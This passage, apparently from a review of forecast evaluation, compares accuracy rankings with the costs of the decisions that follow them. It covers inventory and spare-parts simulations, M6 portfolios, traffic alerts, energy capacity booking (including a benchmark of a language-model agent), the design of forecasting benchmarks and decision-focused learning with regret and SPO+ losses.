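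Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, published figures for seven models on one M5 food department in California. Their simulator is simpler than an order-up-to policy. Each day the shop orders exactly the point forecast, with no safety stock, and pays 1 for each unit left over and 2, 5 or 10 for each unit short. The table gives the average cost per product per day over the last 28 days:

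| | MAE | RMSE | Shortage cost 2 | Shortage cost 5 | Shortage cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent neural network) | 1.243 | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN (convolutional neural network) | 1.293 | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| XGBoost | 1.289 | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.293 | 2.296 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| Holt-Winters | 1.487 | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 |
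| ARIMA | 1.486 | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 7.722 |
| Naive | 1.505 | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

The accuracy and cost rankings match on the large differences. The two neural networks are cheapest at every shortage cost, the two boosted-tree models come next, and the naive forecast is last. The LSTM is the cheapest model when a shortage costs 2, and the Temporal CNN is the cheapest when it costs 5 or 10.

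The orders don't depend on the shortage cost, so each model's cost is its average leftovers plus the shortage cost times its average shortage. Solving for these two quantities from the published costs gives 0.63 units left over and 0.62 units short per day for the LSTM, and 0.70 and 0.60 for the Temporal CNN. The Temporal CNN is therefore cheaper whenever a shortage costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a leftover. Its total error is larger, but more of that error is leftovers, which cost less than shortages.

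This result may be little help in choosing which model a retailer should buy. With a shortage cost of 5, the shop should stock the 83% quantile of demand, but all seven models' point forecasts are well below that, and the shop met only 53% to 63% of demand. A retailer would add a safety stock to either network's forecast, so the better network would be the one whose errors make that safety stock cheaper. Neither MAE nor this simulation measures that.

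Marik and colleagues also define a two-level system in which a distribution centre supplies several stores. The centre orders the sum of the stores' forecasts and, when it runs short, divides its stock among them in proportion to their requests. If all the store forecasts are too low, the centre is short too, and no store can make up the shortfall. Marik and colleagues conclude that errors at the centre do disproportionate damage, but they give costs only for the one-level system, so the size of the effect is unknown.

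### Spare parts

The disagreement between accuracy rankings and inventory costs is greatest for spare parts. In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated failures of truck parts at four dealers over three years, in 48 scenarios with different numbers of trucks and part lifetimes. They trained seven models on the first two years and simulated the third, including the costs of holding stock, orders, rush orders, transport and poor service.

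XGBoost and random forests, both based on decision trees, had the lowest MAE, at 0.43. Croston's method, which estimates the size of demands and the time between them separately, had an MAE of 0.52 but the lowest total cost, at 740,000. Random forests cost 750,000 and XGBoost 820,000, a 9% difference despite their equal MAE. The correlation between MAE and cost within a scenario averaged −0.16, so accuracy was almost useless for predicting cost. Fukuhara and colleagues had tuned every model to minimise MAE, which pulls forecasts towards zero on intermittent data.

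Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found the opposite of what an accuracy ranking should deliver. They tested 38 methods on spare parts that a logistics company supplies under contract. About 70% of the monthly demand figures are zero, and deliveries take six months. The company fulfils an order only if every part in it is available, so Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders and counted the complete ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure of service was −0.56. The table gives some of the methods, with a service target of 80%:

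| | MASE | Stock relative to the naive method | Complete orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 0.96 | 56% |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 57% |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 0.37 | 54% |
| Naive | 1.15 | 1.00 | 63% |
| Croston | 3.38 | 1.42 | 86% |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 1.49 | 91% |

ADIDA forecasts totals over longer periods and splits them up again. The MASE here scales the error in total six-month demand by the error that a three-month average made over the same six months, which is not the standard scaling. The ranking was almost the same with other scales.

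Chin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the direction of the errors. In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM's forecasts were on average 8.3 units too low over a year, and Croston's were 8.9 units too high. Forecasts that are too high in the many months without demand raise the error, but they also raise the stock level, which helps to fill orders. The same trade-off exists within a single method. When Chin and colleagues multiplied TimesFM's forecasts by 0.75, its MASE improved from 0.945 to 0.859, but the share of months with demand in which the company could meet all of it fell from 64% to 59%. Multiplying by 1.39 instead nearly removed the bias and raised the share to 68%, but required 76% more stock.

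The −0.56 correlation therefore partly measures how much each method overstocks, and a company can buy extra stock without choosing a bad forecast. Chin and colleagues tested this by giving each method the safety factor z that minimised its cost. The correlation shrank to −0.28, which was not statistically significant. But safety stock did not help every method. Even with the largest z they tried, TimesFM and the weighted moving average completed only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too high reached 97% or 98%.

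They also traced some of the bias in Chronos-2 to instance normalisation, which subtracts a mean that is far below a typical order when a series is mostly zero. When they calculated the mean and standard deviation only from months with demand, MASE worsened from 0.83 to 0.95, but the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63% without any training.

The reversal depends on the data. Chin and colleagues also measured service part by part, which let them compare three collections. The correlation was −0.58 for the company's parts, −0.17 for Royal Air Force spare parts, and +0.36 for a monthly sample of M5 products, which rarely had a month without sales. The positive correlation fits the results on M3 and on the M5 food department.

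### What the simulations assume

A fixed ordering rule keeps the comparison fair, but a method can score well by compensating for the rule's faults. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found on M5 data that more accurate forecasts generally lower inventory costs, but that optimising the stock policy can save more. Forecasting methods may rank differently once a company improves its policy. Some researchers avoid treating forecasting and ordering separately by training models on the simulated costs, as in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023), which uses the same kind of policy as Petropoulos and colleagues.

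The usual safety stock formula assumes normally distributed errors. In the M3 simulations, all methods fell short of the service targets at every lead time, with the largest shortfall at three months. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute this to skewed errors. A method that forecasts too high benefits from this formula because its bias makes up for the missing safety stock. But the normal assumption does not explain the reversal on spare parts. When Chin and colleagues replaced the formula with quantiles of each method's predicted demand, the correlation became more negative, moving from −0.59 to −0.70.

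Most of the cost ratios are also invented. Marik and colleagues chose 2, 5 and 10, and this choice can affect the result because the winner changes at a ratio of about 3.5. M5 includes Walmart's prices but not its margins, so nobody outside the company can calculate the true ratios. Petropoulos and colleagues left backlog costs out of their score partly because companies find them hard to estimate.

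Costs also differ between products, but these simulations mostly ignore the differences. Fukuhara and colleagues give every part the same price, and Marik and colleagues use the same shortage cost per unit for every product. If that shortage cost were 1, the average cost would equal the MAE. Their test therefore favours MAE over MASE and cannot show whether the weights in MASE or in M5's WRMSSE better reflect what errors on different products cost a retailer.

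Finally, the data may not describe demand. M5 records sales, which can fall short of demand when a store runs out, so a simulation can count holding costs for stock that customers would have bought. Of the 334 series from M3, 256 record sales, shipments or production, and the others include services, which cannot be stocked. Petropoulos and colleagues report similar results for the 256 alone, but these are industry series, and a warehouse orders individual products, whose demand is usually much more erratic.

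## Checking accuracy rankings against trading, alert and capacity decisions

The inventory studies mostly applied the same ordering rule to every method. In other fields, people have more choice in how they act on a forecast. An investor decides how much risk to take, a traffic controller can leave alerts in place or move them, and an electricity supplier books capacity under a contract with its own penalties.

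### Forecasts and portfolios in M6

Every four weeks for almost a year, each team in the M6 competition gave the probability that each of the 100 assets would finish in the lowest, second, third, fourth or highest fifth by return. It also stated how much of its money it would put into each asset or bet against it. The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, scored the two parts separately:

- The ranked probability score (RPS) takes the forecast probabilities of finishing in the lowest fifth, the lowest two fifths and so on, subtracts 1 if the asset did and 0 if it did not, and averages the squares. Lower is better, and giving every fifth a 20% chance scores 0.16.
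- The information ratio is the portfolio's return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Higher is better.

Among the 138 teams that took part from the start and submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. Of all 163 teams on the year-long leaderboard, 38 forecast better than equal probabilities, 47 invested better than an equal holding of all the assets, and 11 did both. About 11 teams (38 × 47/163) would be expected to do both by chance if the two results were unrelated.

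Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the top 20% of teams by average rank on the two scores, and 0.12 among the top 5%. These figures are hard to interpret because selecting teams by their average rank changes the correlation between the two ranks.

The M6 organisers think that most teams worked on the two tracks separately. Each track had its own prizes, so a team could win money on one and ignore the other. The teams with the best portfolios did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately. When the organisers presented the results in 2023, some listeners suggested that many participants had invested without forecasting. The organisers replied that anyone who buys an asset is implicitly forecasting that it will do better than the alternatives.

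Luck and overconfidence probably also weakened the link. Over a single year, a portfolio with no real advantage has an annualised information ratio above 1 or below −1 about one time in three, so one year of returns is weak evidence of who invests best. The RPS penalises overconfidence, and M6's teams were generally overconfident. If a team is certain that an asset will finish in the top fifth and it finishes in the next fifth down, the RPS for that asset is 0.2. Equal probabilities would have scored better, at 0.12, although buying the asset was probably a good decision.

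To find out what the forecasts could have achieved, Makridakis and colleagues built new portfolios from them. They turned each team's probabilities into an expected rank for every asset and shrank the implied returns towards zero, because even good investors' forecasts correlate only slightly with returns. They combined these with a risk model, which estimates how much the assets fluctuate and move together, and chose the portfolio with the highest expected ratio of return to risk. In a second version, the portfolio also had to aim for at least the team's own level of risk, although it often fell short. The table groups the monthly submissions by how well the predicted order of the assets matched the actual order, and gives the median information ratio of each group:

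| Correlation of predicted and actual order | Team's own portfolio | Rebuilt with risk model | Rebuilt with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The teams' portfolios also did better in months when their predicted order was better, so the forecasts and investments were at least somewhat related. The risk model strengthened this link, raising the ratio when the forecasts had some value and making losses worse, relative to risk, when they had none. No team could have known in advance which row it would be in, so the table doesn't show that every team should have used the risk model.

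For the ten teams with the best RPS over the whole year, rebuilding the portfolios raised the mean information ratio from 0.23 to 0.87. The median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50, so a few teams account for much of the gain. For the ten best investors, rebuilding lowered the mean information ratio from 2.05 to 0.65. The organisers conclude that some of these investors were probably lucky, since their own forecasts did not explain their returns.

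### Decisions that depend on order

A portfolio depends mainly on which assets the investor expects to do better than others. An error measure that scores one series at a time can miss this entirely. Suppose two models forecast the returns of two shares:

| | Share X | Share Y |
|---|---|---|
| Actual return | 2% | 1% |
| Model 1 | 3% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 2% |

Both models miss by one percentage point on each share, so they have the same MAE, MSE and MASE. An investor who buys the share with the higher forecast and bets the same amount against the other gains with Model 1 and loses with Model 2. Yet Model 2 has the lower SMAPE, 67 against 120, because Model 1's forecast of zero for one share scores 200.

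Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, ran into this problem when they forecast hourly returns for 1,000 American shares. The foundation models they tried produced almost flat forecasts that ranked the shares in nearly random order. Models they trained themselves on MSE gave similar results.

They found two separate causes. The flatness follows from the mean being the best forecast under MSE. If μ is the predictable part of a return y, the best forecast is μ, and

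spread of the best forecasts / spread of the returns = √(variance of μ / variance of y)

If 1% of the variance of returns is predictable, the best forecasts have only a tenth of the returns' standard deviation. Training on absolute errors doesn't make the forecasts more spread out when the distributions are symmetric, because the median then equals the mean, μ. Small forecasts can be correct, and an investor who only needs their order can multiply them all by the same positive number without changing it.

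The poor order arises instead because a loss that adds up errors series by series does not favor either of two models like those in the table. Wan and colleagues also construct a statistical example in which the expected squared error stays at 1.40 while the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes across the series ranges from 0.03 to 0.37. They surveyed the training losses of 18 foundation models and found none that scores several series together. A perfect model would still order the series correctly, since it would have every μ right, but training in practice selects among imperfect solutions with similar errors.

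As a remedy, they trained the same small network on three losses: MSE, the correlation across shares at each hour, and a combination of the two. To test the forecasts on a decision, they bought the shares with above-average forecasts each hour and bet against the rest, sizing each position in proportion to its forecast's distance from the average. The decision return in the table is this portfolio's mean hourly return divided by its standard deviation, on data after the training period.

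| Training loss | Spread of forecasts relative to returns | Correlation across shares | Squared error relative to the first row | Decision return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.03 | 0.046 | 1 | 0.052 |
| Correlation | 25 | 0.124 | 980 | 0.143 |
| MSE and correlation | 1.7 | 0.126 | 3 | 0.170 |

A benchmark using MSE would rank the first model best, but that model made by far the worst portfolio. The model trained on correlation alone made forecasts 25 times too spread out. This greatly increases its squared error but doesn't change the portfolio, because the portfolio rule divides by the total size of the forecasts. The last two decision returns differ by no more than the variation between training runs. Adding correlation to the loss also improved the order of the forecasts for all 12 standard architectures that Wan and colleagues tried, raising the average correlation from 0.062 to 0.123.

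They then repeated the experiment on hourly changes in trading volume for the same shares, as a negative control. These changes are much more predictable, so if their explanation is right, MSE should already work well. The predictions of the model trained on MSE had a correlation of 0.530 with the actual changes, and the combined loss raised it only to 0.538.

The portfolio results are less realistic than the comparison between losses. An hourly ratio of 0.170 corresponds to an annual ratio of about 7 if the hours are independent, compared with 2.05 for the ten best investors in M6. The calculation leaves out trading costs, which would probably take much of the return from a portfolio that changes every hour. The evidence about order also comes from a single collection of shares.

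Battery trading also depends on order, in this case the order of prices across hours. A battery owner charges when electricity is cheap and sells when it is expensive. If a forecast is €20 too high in every hour of the next day, the owner picks the same hours and, if willing to trade at any price, earns the same amount. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares nine variants of foundation models with two models designed for electricity prices, in Germany, Poland and Spain over five years. Only the TabPFN family, which is pretrained on tables of data, significantly beat both specialised models on MAE, root mean squared error and CRPS in all three markets. TabPFN also made the most money when the owner traded at any price or took more risk. For a more cautious owner, one of the specialised models, a neural network that predicts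 the whole distribution, made more.

The profits from such a simulation are also an imperfect measure of forecast quality. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) examines battery trading as a test of forecasts, using a case study of the German market, and warns of pitfalls in ranking models this way.

### The cost of changing a decision

Changing a decision often costs money. A traffic agency that moves its alerts, for example, has to redirect its crews. Accuracy measures don't include this cost, and the most accurate forecasts can also change the most because they react quickly to new data.

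Suppose a crew can watch one of two junctions each day for ten days. If it follows a reactive forecast, it watches the right junction on nine days but moves six times. If it follows a smoother forecast, it is right on eight days and moves once. If each correct day adds 1 and each move subtracts κ, the reactive forecast scores 9 − 6κ and the smoother one 8 − κ. The reactive forecast scores higher only if κ is below 0.2.

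Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, found the same reversal on hourly traffic data. Several methods produced risk scores, and a fixed rule issued alerts for the 249 highest scores. Kim ranked the forecasts by a version of the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The alerts' value was the reward for correct alerts minus a penalty κ for each change.

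A method that reacted to short-term movements had the best forecasts and, when changes were free, the most valuable alerts. When changes had a cost (κ of 0.5 or 1), a smoother method was more valuable in all 100 runs. The smoother method also did better every time Kim varied the number of alerts between 125 and 500, and in two variants that defined the events to forecast differently.

The same pattern appeared less clearly in a smaller inventory test. A small neural network gave the most accurate forecasts, but it was the wrong choice in 23 of 100 runs when changes were free and in 99 when they were most expensive. A seven-day moving average did best when changes were most expensive. In the M3 inventory simulations, the naive forecast also did badly, largely because its orders were so erratic.

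### How many mismatches survive further checks

The traffic example was a deliberately clear case, so it doesn't show how often rankings differ in general. Kim also examined 362 combinations of data, decision rule and switching cost, covering bike sharing, electricity load, air quality, shop sales, taxis, weather alerts and web traffic. In 155 of them (43%), the most accurate forecaster was not the best one to deploy. Randomly shuffling the winners typically produced about 276 mismatches, so accuracy still matched the best choice much more often than chance would.

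Kim then applied four checks in order. A mismatch had to pass all of them to count as evidence that switching costs had made the best forecaster the wrong choice:

| Requirement | Mismatches that failed |
|---|---|
| The best forecaster is also best to deploy when switching is free | 96 |
| The result does not depend on a near-tie between methods | 2 |
| The loss from deploying the best forecaster is clearly above zero | 32 |
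| The result recurs in enough repetitions | 25 |

None of the 155 cases passed. The 96 in the first row failed because the forecasting score and the value of the decisions already favoured different methods without switching costs, so those costs could not be the cause. A user could lose just as much money from this mismatch of objectives, so these cases are not necessarily false alarms. However, the checks stopped at the first failure, so some of the 96 may also be ties or noise.

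Of the 59 that remained, two depended on near-ties and 32 on differences too uncertain to rely on. The other 25 may have been real but lacked support. When Kim reduced the clear traffic example to 20 runs or fewer, it also failed the checks. The audit is therefore good evidence that a different winner in one comparison is a weak reason to distrust a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard's winner is safe to deploy.

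The mismatch between forecast accuracy and decision quality can depend on the task. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one that simulates the atmosphere, on several weather-dependent decisions. Some differences between the models appeared only when the researchers evaluated decisions, and the ranking could change even between similar tasks. A single decision-based ranking would therefore not have been enough to choose a weather model for every user.

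### Capacity and unequal costs

Forecasts of electricity demand help people decide how much capacity to book and when to run equipment. The cost of a forecast error usually differs between series, between hours, and between forecasts that are too high and too low.

*Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy* (Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition that combined forecasting with scheduling, using data from Monash University in Melbourne. Teams scheduled lectures and battery charging for a month to minimise the electricity bill. They could also submit forecasts of the demand of six buildings and the output of six sets of solar panels for each 15-minute interval. The organisers awarded $18,000 of the $20,000 in prizes for low energy cost and $2,000 for the most accurate forecasts. The bill depended on the combined load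 of all the buildings, so forecast errors for different buildings could cancel out, whereas MASE scores each series separately.

The bill also included a charge based on the highest load in the month. A forecast that was accurate in nearly every interval could still lead to an expensive schedule if it missed the peak, and that error would barely raise its MASE.

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) also counts the cost of the forecast. It has 1,251 cases, 1,091 on electricity demand in the United States and 160 on cycle hire in London. In each, a language model agent, which can use tools, has to book capacity for eight three-hour blocks of a day, one or seven days ahead. Each unit of unused capacity costs 0.3, and each unit of unmet demand costs between 1 and 2, depending on the time of day. If the hours were independent choices, the newsvendor rule would put the best capacity for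 an hour between the 77% and 87% quantiles of demand. They are not quite independent, because the contract limits how much capacity can change from one block to the next.

Agents can use simple historical methods for free or buy forecasts from three foundation models with credits, at prices based on computing time. An optimiser then turns the chosen forecast into a plan. The score for each case is

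½ × (excess loss / typical excess loss of a simple method + credits spent / credit budget)

where the excess loss is the loss above that of a plan made with perfect knowledge of demand. Lower is better. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with policies that use one method in every case:

| | Decision loss | Share of credit budget spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.304 | 2.5% | 0.40 |
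| Chronos-2 | 0.305 | 95.7% | 0.87 |
| Chronos-Bolt Tiny | 0.309 | 34.4% | 0.60 |
| Past demand at the same hour | 0.317 | 0% | 0.51 |
| Perfect knowledge of demand | 0.268 | – | 0 |

Chronos-2 had the lowest decision loss of the seven fixed or automatic policies that Nagashima tested, but the worst score once the price of its forecasts was included. It spent almost the whole budget to close slightly less than a quarter of the gap in loss between the free method and perfect knowledge. GPT-6 Astra had about the same loss as Chronos-2, but it bought only short-horizon forecasts from Chronos-Bolt Tiny, a small and cheap model, and used free methods otherwise.

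On 16 cases, Nagashima told GPT-6 Astra to minimise either the decision loss alone or the score that includes the credits. With the second instruction, it spent 98.5% fewer credits and its decision loss rose by 1.6%. Access to foundation models alone does not explain the agent's judgement. None of the eight local configurations, which used smaller open-weight language models, beat the free method based on past demand at the same hour, and access to the forecasts did not significantly improve any of their scores.

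The equal weighting of loss and credits is a preference, and Nagashima says it is not an economic exchange rate. GPT-6 Astra stayed first whether loss or credits had three quarters of the weight. Chronos-Bolt Tiny overtook the free method when the decision loss counted more, so the order of the fixed policies depends on how much weight the price of a forecast gets. The cases cover only 16 dates, and the contracts are simulated. In a second run on 100 cases, GPT-6 Astra again came first, but its lead over the best fixed policy was no longer statistically significant.

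## Building decision costs into a benchmark or a training objective

VN2 and M6 scored entrants on the results of their decisions, but most forecasting benchmarks still rank models by measures such as MASE. Whether those benchmarks should change depends partly on how developers respond to a published measure.

### The argument over cost-based losses

Developers train on the published measure or a close variant, as Smyl and the N-BEATS team did for M4. They keep the changes that improve it, and buyers then choose from the top of the leaderboard. If organisers picked the measure because it was easy to calculate, much of this effort may go into reducing errors that cost nobody anything. On intermittent products, MASE rewards better forecasts of the median, which is often zero, and few shops would want to stock that amount. A developer who greatly improved forecasts of the 99% quantile would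 gain nothing on fev-bench, which scores no quantile above 90%.

Defenders of common measures have several good replies. One is that nobody outside a company knows its costs, and often nobody inside does either. Kourentzes and colleagues note that the cost of having too little stock is particularly hard to obtain. But even a rough guess can be much better than none. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, a leftover costs $1, and the shop knows only that a shortage costs between $3 and $20. It guesses $9 and stocks the 90% quantile. The table gives its average daily cost if the true figure is at either end of the range:

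| True shortage cost | Best stock level | Stock level for the guess of $9 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $12.7 | $14.7 | $16.0 |
| $20 | $20.8 | $22.8 | $83.8 |

Using the guess costs at most 16% more than perfect knowledge would. Stocking the median, which amounts to guessing $1, costs 26% more in one case and four times as much in the other.

Costs also differ between users, so the best model does too. If a benchmark fixed the shortage cost at five times the leftover cost, developers would aim for the 83% quantile as narrowly as they now aim for the median. This is a strong objection to using any single cost function, but a benchmark can score forecasts under several.

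Simulating decisions adds further assumptions, such as the ordering rule. In simulations of spare parts stock, some methods did well because their high forecasts made up for a rule that held too little safety stock. A common error measure avoids these assumptions and lets readers compare results from different papers. Researchers who chose their own costs could pick ones that favoured their new method. Organisers can prevent that by fixing the costs in advance, though a benchmark that mixes beer, electricity and share prices would need a separate decision problem for each.

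The last reply is Granger's point that a good predictive distribution can serve every user. This is a reason to score distributions instead of point forecasts, but the choice of quantiles still matters because real models are wrong somewhere in the distribution. A model that forecasts the centre very well and the upper tail poorly can have the best average score across nine quantiles and still be expensive for a retailer.

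I find these replies convincing as arguments against a universal cost function, but much weaker as a defence of ranking models by median accuracy when users need another quantile.

### What benchmark organisers can do

The easiest improvement is to name the summary that entrants should submit, as Gneiting recommends. This takes one sentence and stops entrants from losing because they guessed the wrong one. It doesn't help a user who needs a different summary.

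Organisers can also weight series by value, as M5 did with dollar sales. This needs only prices as extra data, but it makes the results noisier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 products share half the weight equally and the other 990 share the rest. If the differences between two models vary independently and by similar amounts across products, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 40 products. Organisers should therefore publish the unweighted result too.

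Scoring by cost still leaves the question of how much each product should count. According to *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, VN2 used the same costs per unit for every product. Average weekly sales ranged from about 0.3 to 99 units, so the fast sellers must have had most of the influence on the total. That weighting is right only if a unit of error costs the same for every product.

A benchmark can also score the quantiles that users need, over the period for which they need them. Suppose a shop's daily sales are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 3. The 90% quantile of one day's sales is 13.8. Multiplying it by ten gives 138, but the 90% quantile of ten-day sales is only 112. A shop that needs stock for ten days therefore needs a forecast of the total, which can't be derived from daily quantiles without further assumptions. Evaluating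 high quantiles also takes a lot of test data. Even if the forecast of the 99% quantile is perfect, sales will stay at or below it throughout a holdout of 28 independent days in about 75% of series.

For some decisions, no quantile is enough. Liu's (2026) tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* describes counterexamples with several products in which no single set of demand figures leads to the best order. Organisers who want to score such decisions have to ask for a joint distribution or the decisions themselves.

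A benchmark can report results across a range of cost ratios, much like a Murphy diagram, so that readers can look up the results for their own ratio. But there may be no model that is best at every ratio. In the M5 food department, the model with the lowest decision cost changed when a shortage cost about 3.5 times as much as a leftover. Readers who want one number will average the results, and the average again assumes a particular mix of users.

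Simulating a fixed decision rule is more demanding, because entrants must supply new forecasts for every decision. Only this step, though, accounts for lead times and stock carried over from earlier periods. In VN2, entrants ordered stock for 599 store–product pairs once a week for six weeks, and the simulator ran for two more weeks to account for the last deliveries. They submitted orders, so the score measured the forecast and the ordering rule together. If organisers collected forecasts and applied the same rule to all of them, they could compare the forecasts more fairly, though the rule could still favour some entrants, as happened with spare parts.

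Organisers should declare a winner only when the difference is statistically clear and recurs over time. Even Kim's cleanest examples needed about 30 repetitions to pass such checks. Strict checks will miss some real differences, which seems acceptable when a retailer might replace its forecasting system because of a result.

### Fitting a model to its stock results

A company that knows its own ordering rule can go further and train its model on the outcome. Kourentzes and colleagues did this with 229 household and hygiene products from a British manufacturer, each with 173 weeks of sales. They used simple exponential smoothing, which has only two numbers to fit: the starting level and the smoothing parameter α. A search routine

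1. proposes values for the two numbers;
2. simulates the company's orders over the training period with the resulting forecasts;
3. calculates the squared gap between the target service level and the one achieved;
4. adjusts the values and repeats until the gap stops shrinking.

Kourentzes and colleagues compared this with fitting the same model to squared errors in several ways. The table gives results on the last 52 weeks, relative to ordinary one-week squared errors, where a figure below 1 is an improvement:

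| Lead time | Fitted to | Weekly error | Error in lead-time total | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Squared error in lead-time total | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.067 |
| 3 weeks | Stock simulation, 90% target | 1.033 | 1.086 | 0.678 |
| 3 weeks | Stock simulation, 99% target | 1.062 | 1.157 | 0.376 |
| 5 weeks | Squared error in lead-time total | 0.994 | 0.980 | 1.108 |
| 5 weeks | Stock simulation, 90% target | 1.009 | 1.028 | 0.745 |
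| 5 weeks | Stock simulation, 99% target | 1.023 | 1.089 | 0.473 |

The simulation made the forecasts less accurate but much less biased. Kourentzes and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at up to 9%, although their table shows 16% for the three-week total with a 99% target. A benchmark that ranked models by accuracy would have put the simulation-based version last, even though it gave better stock results. Service was closer to the target, and for the same amount of stock the company would have had fewer shortages than with any of the squared-error versions.

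Part of the gain may come from the safety stock. For one product, fitting to squared errors gave an α of 0.033 and fitting to the simulation gave 0.356. The formula for safety stock contains α, because a level that moves more makes future demand more uncertain. With a three-week lead time, the change in α alone raises the safety stock by 34%. Fitting to the simulation may therefore have partly corrected a safety stock that was too small, which a company could also do directly. But that can't be the whole explanation, since a larger safety stock alone would not reduce shortages at the same stock level.

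The method is harder to use than ordinary fitting. Squared error changes smoothly with the two parameters and, for this model, has a single best solution. The service level changes only when a week switches between having enough stock and too little, and with about 120 training weeks each switch moves it by 0.8 percentage points. Wide ranges of parameter values therefore give the same result, and a search that starts in one of them can get stuck, so Kourentzes and colleagues started theirs from many points. They also warn that the usual statistical criteria for choosing between models no longer apply, and that the best parameters change with the service target or the treatment of unmet demand.

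### Predicting the order directly

Some methods skip the demand forecast and predict the order quantity directly. Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute (2025), in *Integrating Forecasting and Inventory Decisions Using Machine Learning*, tested this approach at three large Belgian food companies. The approach produced substantial savings on products with smoother sales. It did worse than forecasting first and then calculating the order on erratic products, whose sales vary widely in size, and on lumpy ones, which also have many periods without sales. According to the editor's summary in *Foresight*, better forecasts did not necessarily lead to better inventory decisions.

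The result for lumpy products is a little surprising, because accuracy rankings are least reliable for these products, so training on the order should help most there. A likely reason is that the cost of an order depends heavily on a few large sales, so the model has few useful examples to learn from. A forecasting method that assumes a shape for the distribution can also learn from the smaller sales.

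*Supervised learning for integrated forecasting and inventory control*, by van der Haar, Wellens and colleagues, extends the idea to orders over several periods. Its method uses custom loss functions and accounts for promotions and trends without assuming a distribution for demand.

### Regret as a training loss

Decision-focused learning is the general name for training a prediction model on the quality of the decisions that follow. It usually concerns decisions that a solver, a program that finds the best option within given constraints, makes from the predictions. The loss is the regret:

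regret = cost of the decision taken − cost of the best decision in hindsight

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey, illustrate it with a choice between two items, worth 2.5 and 3. The best choice is the second, and choosing the first has a regret of 0.5. The table shows five predictions, the last four of which come from the survey:

| Predicted values | Squared error | Item chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
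|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 and 2.7 | 0.18 | first | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | second | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 4 | 2 | second | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | second | 0 | 0 |

The prediction with by far the smallest squared error (first row) leads to the wrong choice, and the one with the largest (last row) leads to the right choice.

Regret is a difficult loss to train on. If a model raises its prediction for the second item from 2 to 2.1 in the second row, the choice and the regret stay the same. Neural networks learn by following small improvements in the loss, so here they have nothing to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a substitute called SPO+. For a choice between two items, it reduces to

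SPO+ = max(0, true lead − 2 × predicted lead)

where the lead is the value of the better item minus that of the other. Raising the prediction from 2 to 2.1 lowers this loss from 1.5 to 1.3, so training moves in the right direction. The loss reaches zero when the predicted lead is at least half the true one.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with full knowledge of the distribution, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the distribution of the unknown values is continuous and symmetric around its mean. Many sales and price distributions are lopsided, so the guarantee may not apply to them. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) starts from the squared error and filters out the parts that cannot affect the decision. For example, if a company must invest a fixed budget, overestimating every return by the same amount does not change how it should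 divide the money.

Training on regret also makes the forecasts less useful to anyone else who relies on them. Liu notes that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves the regret unchanged. Predictions of 25 and 30 lead to the same choice as 2.5 and 3, so a manager could not rely on the model's output to set a sales budget. Training also takes more computation, because the solver generally has to run for every training example in every pass through the data.

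### When forecasting first does as well

Decision-focused training helps most when the model cannot represent the true relationship. Liu gives the example of choosing between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the costs closely overall, but it puts the switch between roads where the conditions variable is about 4 instead of about 1. A line with larger errors leads to better choices if it puts the switch in the right place.

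Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared fitting a distribution first with choosing its parameters to minimise the cost of past decisions. They prove that, with enough data, fitting first has lower regret when the assumed family of distributions contains the true one, and higher regret when it doesn't. They explain that when the family contains the true distribution, regret grows roughly with the square of the errors in the parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, minimises those errors in large samples.

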